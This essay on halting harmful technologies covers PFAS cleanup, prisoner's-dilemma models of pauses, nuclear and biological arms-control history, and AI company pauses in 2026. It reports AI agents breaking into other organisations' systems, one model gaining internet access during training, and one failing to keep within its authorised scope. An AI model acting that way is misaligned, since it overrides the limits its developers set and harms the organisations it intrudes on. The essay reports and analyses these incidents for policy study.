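Repair can reduce the stock a technology leaves behind, or keep it away from people. Repair is cheapest while the stock is still in one place. A refrigerator holds its CFCs until somebody breaks it open, so collecting and destroying the gas is much easier than removing it from the stratosphere. The Multilateral Fund is paying for 127 countries to count the gas that remains in old equipment and plan its disposal, and in 2026 the treaty's members approved a new way of destroying it with superheated steam. South Georgia,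 an island in the South Atlantic, got rid of its rats for about £10 million, because glaciers divided them into separate populations that helicopters could bait one after another.

Cleanup costs rise steeply once an accumulated pollutant has spread. The Forever Pollution Project, a group of European journalists and scientists, estimated in 2025 that cleaning up PFAS in Europe would cost €95 billion over twenty years if emissions stopped and the work covered only the older, longer molecules. If emissions continued and the work included the shortest molecules, it would cost about €2 trillion. Stopping emissions accounts for part of the difference, but the project's figures do not separate its effect from that of excluding the shortest molecules. Filters can make tap water safe much sooner, but the used filters then contain the PFAS.

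The IPCC's estimate implies that lowering the global temperature by 0.1°C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would cost $22 trillion at $100 a tonne, a price that developers of machines that capture it from the air hope to reach. Restoring damaged ecosystems would require $296 billion a year by 2030, according to a United Nations report described by Daily Sabah. Governments and companies now spend $64–133 billion a year.

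Removing a poison does not necessarily undo what it did. In an American trial published in 2001, doctors gave 780 young children with raised blood lead either a drug that draws lead out of the body or a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead, but the children who took it did no better on later intelligence tests than those who took the placebo. The lead had already affected their brains. The decay formula leaves out damage that remains after the stock is gone.

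Compensation gives people something else in place of what they lost. It works well for losses of money. A postmaster who was wrongly made to pay the Post Office £20,000 can get the money back with interest, but not the years in between. Compensation also depends on somebody being able to pay. The American company 3M agreed in 2023 to pay public water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over PFAS. But Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and since 1995 the trust set up for its victims has paid most of them between 5% and 10% of the value it assigns to their claims. Such shortfalls are likely to be common with diseases that develop slowly, because the company may fail before its victims fall ill.

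Compensation for a death goes to the family. It may be fair, and the prospect of paying it may make companies more careful, but the person who died gets nothing from it. Governments put a value on lives when they decide how much to spend on safety. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a measure that prevents one death among them is worth £2 million to the group. That figure is what people would pay to reduce a small risk before they know who will die. It does not mean that any of them would agree to be killed for £2 million, or that the money could compensate the person who dies.

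Repairing an ecosystem likewise requires survivors. Conservationists can breed northern quolls in captivity and release them on islands without toads as long as some quolls are left. If a species has died out, geneticists may be able to give a living relative some of its traits, but the result would be a new animal. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to carry out a repair, pay for it or benefit from it.

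## Getting every developer and country to stop

The Montreal Protocol worked because almost every country joined it, and a country that stayed out had little to gain. Powerful technologies are usually harder to halt. A developer that stops alone falls behind rivals that continue, and it may be unable to tell whether a rival that promised to stop has done so. Even if every developer stops, they will still know how to resume the work.

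### The incentive to continue

Suppose two developers, A and B, are working on the same risky technology, and each can stop or continue. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer to stop together and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Developers can end up in one even if they aren't greedy and don't doubt the danger.

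An agreement to stop helps only if each side has a good chance of catching the other breaking it. Suppose A agrees to stop but continues in secret, and with probability *p*, B finds out and starts again. A gets 1 if B finds out and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so A does better by cheating only if *p* is below a third. That is a fairly low standard for inspectors to meet. But if being the only one with the technology were worth 12 instead of 4, A would do better by cheating unless *p* was above 9/11, or 82%. The larger a technology's expected benefits, the better the verification has to be, and large expected benefits are the usual reason for going ahead under a stop policy.

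If the technology were dangerous to whoever built it, continuing alone might be worth only 2, and A would rather stop as long as B did too. If B stops with probability *q*, stopping is worth 3*q* to A and continuing is worth 1 + *q*, so A should stop if *q* is above a half. Rivals in this position need reassurance that the other will stop more than they need the threat of punishment. But A and B may disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and then reassurance would persuade only one of them to stop.

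An agreement to stop is more likely to be broken the more developers it includes. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with two developers, 60% with ten, and 36% with twenty.

Developers may also want to stop later than a regulator would. *Robust Technology Regulation* gives several possible reasons: they may mind risk less, bear only part of the harm, or take an outsized share of the gain. If the harm would come as a rare disaster, each month without one makes a developer a little more confident. That can be just enough to justify continuing, month after month, when a regulator with the same information would have stopped.

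### Nuclear weapons after 1945

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to destroy them once international controls were working. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators.

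The American report on which Baruch based his plan had rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspectors. A reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. If only the international authority could legally run such a plant, discovering any other plant would be a clear warning.

The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that reversed the steps: countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out the controls separately. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm and then trust a closed country, while the American plan required the Soviet government to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its bomb project when the Americans still had bombs. In December a United Nations commission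 approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

Better inspection probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he might not have accepted any terms that left the United States as the only country that had built one.

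Governments largely ended one harmful activity, open-air nuclear testing, but their first attempt failed. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated. The halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret. This gave it a head start on the United States, which resumed testing two weeks later.

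In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. A small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Governments could detect tests in the air without entering the country by collecting radioactive debris that drifted across borders.

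The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China did not sign it and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop anyone from developing nuclear weapons. Together, the first three countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The tests they gave up were easy for others to detect and could be replaced by underground ones.

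South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and announced this in 1993. International inspectors checked its account by comparing production records with the remaining stock of enriched uranium. South African engineers still knew how to build a bomb, but without the uranium they could not have done so quickly. So a technology can sometimes be halted even when people still know how to build it, as long as it also needs something scarce that inspectors can count.

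### Biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. From about 1973, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made civilian medicines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

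The violation involved tens of thousands of people but went unproven for about sixteen years, and it was exposed mainly because people talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

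Ordinary inspections would probably not have exposed it quickly. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before an inspector arrives and regrow them afterwards from a tiny sample. From 1995 negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research.

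The lack of verification also made honest compliance less useful. The United States did end its offensive programme, starting in 1969, but Soviet scientists who later described their own work said they had assumed the Americans were continuing theirs in secret. In the payoff table, *p* was close to zero and *q* was also low.

| | What outsiders could see | What countries had to give up | What happened |
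|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of nuclear weapons, 1946 | little without inspectors inside the country | the bomb, or the hope of one | no agreement |
| Ban on atmospheric tests, 1963 | fallout, from abroad | little, since underground tests remained legal | signatories complied |
| Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | almost nothing | weapons that the Americans thought they could do without | the Soviet Union cheated |

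Verifying a halt to AI development would be more like verifying a ban on biological weapons than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the photograph will not show whether the computers inside are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies found that their own *agents* (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' computers.

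| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | from April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | three to four months |
| An AI system entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | the Australian government received a report on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | about a week |
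| An OpenAI model gained internet access during training | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | about five days |

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The company Hugging Face hosts AI models for others to download. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the July attack also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

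These intervals are very short compared with those for asbestos. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, which presumably helped. The companies could take much longer when nobody outside was looking. The blogger Zvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had overlooked a related problem in its training for months, and found it only because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The dates of the Medicare incident do not show how much of the 84 days passed before anyone noticed, and how much passed between then and somebody telling the government.

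Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was small. But he worries that in six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If it takes only six months, an interval of 84 days would use up nearly half of that time.

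### What the companies stopped

OpenAI responded to the July attack with a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* for models that it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it practises. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August and said that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run. Smaller runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

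The September incident led to a broader halt. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped using them internally for work that involved software tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, it searched its systems for weaknesses and repaired some that nobody had known about. It also cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models.

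In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's record over the year is less consistent. Its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The withdrawal is understandable, since a company that keeps such a pledge while its rivals continue gets the zero in the payoff table, but the pledge was most needed when rivals were continuing.

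Anthropic then held back some work anyway. In August it announced that it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model's *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay. He promised to extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by January.

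| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning for models due for release | two weeks | smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, September | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no new date | existing products |
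| Anthropic, August | outside hacking tests and riskier training | several weeks | other training |
| Anthropic, November | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | smaller research projects and sales |

Anthropic's delay is partial. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay and that the company had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Amodei admits that the smaller projects will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to help build a stronger one.

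Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened, since nobody else saw the original date or will see training start. It does accept that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, and a company that makes false statements to investors takes a legal risk.

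Amodei's answer to the problem is *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to match it. But Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not let evaluators see everything an employee can, partly to protect their intellectual property. The United States gave much the same reason in 2001 for rejecting inspections of biological laboratories.

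### Calls for everyone to slow down

Many people in the industry say openly that they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The tools for a deliberate slowdown do not yet exist, and the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

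On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Each was free to slow down on its own, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that much of the industry's progress has come from competition, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI later said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public in November and raised about $81 billion.

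The companies cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down either. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. In many countries, competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, even for safety.

The American government offered little support for a slowdown. On 14 September, President Trump responded to the CEOs' call for one by saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal mainly to rivalry with China. It adds that Congress is divided and that major safety laws or global cooperation look unlikely before a serious incident. If that is right, the United States is by default following a policy of trying to stop AI only after serious harm appears.

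On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would review their own systems and have outsiders review them too. He said the same day that he would never stifle the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). His government did agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Two months later the companies tried again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's head proposed a law to slow the most advanced AI development, with independent testing and evaluators inside every leading company. Under his proposal, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, and regulators could block training or releases. The heads of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and common standards so that a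 company that took more time over safety would not fall behind (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

By early December the United States had passed no new law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the rules and small ones could not. That suspicion is reasonable, since the companies asking for rules would help shape them, but the rules may still be needed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the law to apply only to the leading companies.

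After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the accord's signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced deadlines limits how fast a company may develop AI.

A law that bound every American company would still not bind Chinese ones. Amodei thinks a complete pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the companies would probably lose their lead if they slowed down for longer than that.

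Some critics think that would not be nearly enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose that the United States pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

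Baruch and the Soviet delegates similarly disagreed over who should take the first risk. A pause by one country would be much easier to reverse than the destruction of its bombs, so the first step in Lifland's plan is less risky than the one Moscow demanded in 1946. But the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 showed that one side can use a pause to prepare in secret. If a Chinese company prepared a large training run this way during an American pause, the Americans might find out only when it released the model. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments use their talks on AI to prepare verification methods.

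### Did the stop policy work in 2026?

People who trust AI companies to stop can point to several decisions that lost the companies time or money. OpenAI halted training twice within three months, shelved a product it could have sold, and says its stricter security rules caused great expense and delay. Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for a new incident. DuPont, by comparison, took thirteen years to act on its promise to stop making CFCs. The AI companies also acted earlier than most industries in this history, responding to incidents that had hurt nobody.

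A sceptic can accept all of this and still not be reassured. OpenAI discovered the July attack 73 days before its second pause ended on 1 October, and its two pauses covered 25 of those days. Each pause applied to only part of the company's work, and the company itself decided when it was safe to resume. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but, as with DuPont's promise, the company itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

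The pauses also look short compared with the speed of development. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a year with a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses and notifies the others, who then pause related work as well. Something like this happened in August, when Anthropic suspended some of its work after OpenAI's incident. But it didn't happen again in September, when OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models on about the 20th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd.

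The events of 2026 are fairly good evidence that an AI company can halt its own work within days once it knows about a problem, if it expects the halt to be short. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued, because none has tried. Ya Libnan reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already want their companies to stop training new models entirely, but neither company has agreed to do so.

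### Published model weights

A halt to training would not affect models that people already have. An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces. If a company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can switch the model off or correct it for every user at once. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, and the company cannot get the copies back.

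In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the weights of a model called LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already copied them. Since then Meta and many other companies have published weights deliberately.

Publishing a model lets researchers study it closely and lets small companies adapt it without paying a large company or depending on its servers. But users can also remove many of the safeguards with a little further training. If somebody later finds a dangerous fault in the model, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a user who wants to misuse the model will keep the old version.

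Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. This is one reason for Anthropic's six-week delay, and the company is using part of that time to protect its weights. It now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, according to UA.News.

Hardware can limit the damage for a while, because the largest models run only on expensive chips. A government that controlled those chips could keep many people from using a published model, much as South Africa's engineers kept the knowledge but lacked the uranium. But enriched uranium stays difficult to make, while computing gets cheaper. If the cost of running a model halves every year, a model that costs $1 million a year to run today will cost about $1,000 a year in ten years, and anyone who has kept a copy of the weights will be able to run it.

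## Ways to keep a stop possible

A company that does not publish its model's weights keeps the power to withdraw the model. Developers and governments can also preserve the power to stop in other ways, but they must act before any harm appears. Each method helps with only some of the five steps of a successful stop, and each has drawbacks even if the technology turns out to be harmless.

### Technologies that are easy to correct

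According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge took from Popper the view that people will always make mistakes. He did not expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma, and he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. He also wanted societies to keep several technologies available for the same purpose, so that they would not depend on any one. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred the option with the lowest fixed costs, because people would lose less money if it failed.

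Keeping a stop possible often means building many small units instead of a few large ones, and giving up some economies of scale. Suppose a country can build one large power plant for £1,000 million, or ten small ones, one a year, for £120 million each. The design may have a fault that makes every plant worthless.

| | Spent on one large plant | Spent on small plants |
|---|---|---|
| The design is sound | £1,000 million | £1,200 million |
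| A fault appears after a year of use | £1,000 million | £240 million |
| A fault appears after ten years of use | £1,000 million | £1,200 million |

If any fault would appear within a year, the small plants are the better choice when the chance of a fault is above about 21%. If it would take ten years to appear, all the small plants would already be built, and the country would have paid extra for nothing. Small units shorten the decision lag because less money is at stake, but they don't help with harms that are slow to appear.

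Collingridge also explained why planners tend to choose large units anyway. They forecast generous growth in demand, just in case, and build big power stations to meet it. Customers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which seems to confirm the forecast. Expanding the existing system then looks safer than trying an alternative. He called this the "hedging circle".

Keeping alternatives in use also preserves a comparison group, which the Post Office lost once every branch used Horizon. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends running small-scale experiments and adopting reforms that would make AI easier to give up. For instance, a school that used language models could keep some courses and examinations that work without them.

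Collingridge's advice suits power stations and irrigation schemes better than things that copy themselves. The first cane toads were a small, cheap project that needed no special infrastructure, but they multiplied beyond control. Small units can also make a ban harder to enforce. Governments could stop CFCs partly because a handful of companies made most of them, and they would have struggled to police ten thousand workshops.

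Genus and Stirling add that small steps may be too slow for a problem like climate change, which requires large changes soon. They also point out that Collingridge wanted each affected group to have a veto, but never explained how to decide who was affected. If the makers of a harmful technology were among those groups, they could veto a decision to end it.

### Testing in confinement

A trial on a limited number of people can reveal a harm before everyone depends on the product. Guerreiro and colleagues built a two-period model of when a regulator should require such a trial. In the first period, the regulator either lets a developer release a new AI product to everyone or limits it to a test on a certain number of users. In the second, the regulator reviews the results and either approves the product or has it withdrawn.

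In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, more testers improve the chance of learning something, but each additional tester adds less. With a middling value for how quickly people learn, that chance is the square root of the number of testers divided by the smallest number certain to reveal something. If that number is 10,000, then 2,500 testers have a 50% chance and 100 have a 10% chance. In Gans's model, by contrast, 1% of full use has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. Because the first few testers add so much to the chance of learning something, Guerreiro and colleagues find that some testing is always worthwhile if a product is too risky to release at once but might prove good enough later, though they leave out the fixed cost of running a test.

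A developer left to itself would usually test on too many people, because it bears only part of any harm to outsiders and because, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume, it is more optimistic than the rest of society. Under the square-root rule, a developer that sees twice as much benefit in a test, relative to its cost, wants four times as many testers.

Economists often recommend a tax in such cases, so that the developer pays for the harm it does. Suppose each user gets a benefit worth 10 from the product, and the developer must pay for any damage to other people. Society expects damage of 15 per user, but the developer expects 6. The developer therefore expects to keep 4 per user after paying and releases the product, although society expects a loss of 5. The tax would have worked if the two had agreed about the risk.

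The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the damage. This works for the final decision, because the regulator can charge nothing for a product that looks safe enough and take all the revenue from one that does not. But at the same tax rate, an optimistic developer will still run a larger test than a pessimistic one. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. A limit on the number of testers avoids this problem, because every developer in the model is at least as keen to test as society is and so will test up to the limit, whatever it believes.

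Financial regulators already run confined tests, known as *regulatory sandboxes*. Britain introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary test of this kind. But Anthropic chose how many organisations to include, and according to Guerreiro and colleagues, a company making that choice would tend to include too many.

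The scheme depends on being able to undo the test. In the model, withdrawing the product ends all harm, and short-term damage is, on average, a fair guide to long-term damage. But diethylstilbestrol would have passed a one-year test and gone on sale. If even the first release is irreversible, there is no second decision to make, and the regulator should permit the product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbid it otherwise.

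Confinement can also fail, so withholding a product from release does not always protect the public. The OpenAI model that gained internet access in September 2026 was still in training.

### A limit on the speed of growth

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator makes one decision after one test, but many products keep growing for years while evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a technology can grow in each period. The regulator might allow 1,000 users in the first year, 3,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third if nothing goes wrong, but hold the number at 1,000 if a harm appears in the first year. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax. Growth in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is irreversible, so the regulator can prevent further growth but cannot take the product back from the first 1,000 users.

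Limiting how fast a technology's use can grow reduces the damage during the detection and decision lags, but doesn't shorten either lag. The household device described earlier injured 310 people in five years while its use doubled every year. If a regulator had limited growth to 20% a year, the device would have injured about 74. But if the device had been harmless, the limit would have deprived customers of about three quarters of its benefit in those years.

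The regulator has to set the cap without knowing everything the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose capping expansion at the pace the regulator would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only the public evidence.

A cap on expansion works because the firm is more eager to expand than society is. Suppose further growth is worth 10 to each if the technology is good. If it is harmful, society loses 10 but the firm loses only 5. Society would want to hold back if the chance of harm were above one half, but the firm would hold back only if it were above two thirds. So if the firm discovers a fault and slows down, society would have wanted it to, and if the firm carries on, the cap still limits the damage.

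On average, then, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the project itself. It may still miss some benefits, because a firm with good private evidence that its product is safe has to wait until the public evidence also supports this.

A regulator might also want to abandon its own policy later. If it had promised to hold a product at 1,000 users for five years, and the evidence after two years was very favorable, it would be tempted to break the promise. A firm that expected this might build a factory to supply a million users and then ask for an exemption. Under the adaptive limit, the regulator sets each year's cap at the level it would choose anyway, given the latest evidence and the scale already reached, so it has no reason to abandon the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy with the same guarantee has this property.

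*Robust Technology Regulation*, their earlier paper, explains why the cap must be hard. A firm may keep expanding because each month without a disaster makes it more confident. Under an ordinary tax on each unit of growth, the possible harm to society has no limit. A hard cap stops the expansion however confident the firm has become.

These results rest on some demanding assumptions:

- There is one firm, and it has no rivals abroad.
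- Apart from their different stakes, the firm and society want the same thing. A firm in the model never holds back a useful product to protect sales of an older one.
- The technology is either good or harmful, and a larger scale makes it better or worse accordingly.
- The regulator can measure the scale.
- The regulator always acts in society's interest.

The last of these is the most doubtful, given the history of asbestos and leaded petrol. The mathematics shows that an honest regulator would keep enforcing the limit, but one under pressure from a large industry might not.

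Scale may also be hard to measure. A regulator can count a drug's patients, but for AI it would have to choose among users, computing power and some test of ability. A firm could then grow in whichever way the regulator did not measure. The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law is a simple speed limit, though its length does not depend on evidence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm.

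### Stopping conditions and independent monitors

Even when a technology is introduced slowly, someone has to decide what results would justify stopping it. If the project's supporters decide this only after bad results appear, they can find a reason to continue. Researchers who run large medical trials therefore often agree in advance on the results that would make them stop, and have an independent committee watch for them.

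In the 1990s millions of American women were taking hormones after the menopause, partly because doctors hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative gave 16,608 women either a combination of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. In May 2002 the number of breast cancers crossed a limit the researchers had set before the trial, and the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial. The women stopped taking the pills after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

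The combination caused about eight extra cases of breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women who took it. Comparison with the placebo group revealed this small increase in a common illness, and the boundary and the committee made the decision quick.

The boundary has to account for repeated checks, because a committee that keeps looking will eventually see something alarming by chance. If it checks the data five times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6% at each check brings the total back to 5%, but makes the committee slower to recognise a real harm.

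People may also read too much into a stop. The women in the trial were 63 on average, and later analyses suggested a better balance of benefit and risk for women who started hormones soon after the menopause. Many doctors now think younger women gave up a useful treatment because of a result that did not apply to them.

Stopping conditions fail if the developer can interpret or change them alone, as DuPont could with its promise about CFCs and Anthropic could with its pledge to pause. They also cannot cover a harm that nobody has thought of. A permission that expires deals with both problems, because the developer has to make a new case for continuing. If doubts remain when it runs out, the product comes off the market.

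The European Union first approves a pesticide's active substance for up to ten years, and the manufacturer then has to apply for renewal. In 2022, regulators had not finished reviewing the weedkiller glyphosate in time, so the European Commission extended its approval for a year, as the law allows when the delay is not the manufacturer's fault. The extension was fair to the manufacturer, but it kept glyphosate on sale because the review was late. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years.

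### Money set aside for damage

A company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns. Suppose a product would earn a company 50 but has a 5% chance of causing 2,000 in damage. The expected damage is 100, so the company should not sell it. But if the company is worth only 200, it can lose at most 200, so its expected loss is 10 and it will sell the product.

If a regulator makes the company buy insurance against the full 2,000, the premium will be at least 100 and the sale will no longer be profitable. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a cap on companies' losses strengthens the case for such measures, which take effect before any harm. Insurance also gives the insurer a financial reason to investigate the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies, much as insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918.

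A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start mining. But some states accepted a large company's own promise to pay instead of a deposit or an insurer's guarantee. Three of the largest companies that had made such promises filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016.

A fund makes it easier to order a stop, because the money for cleaning up and compensating victims is already set aside. But it is hard to decide how large the fund should be when nobody knows what the harm will be, and a very large deposit would keep small companies out of the market. Wildavsky made the same complaint about precaution in general.

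### The recombinant DNA pause

All these methods allow a technology to begin. Biologists in the 1970s went further and paused some of their work before it had harmed anyone.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped from the laboratory, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, new methods had made it much easier to join DNA from different species into *recombinant DNA*.

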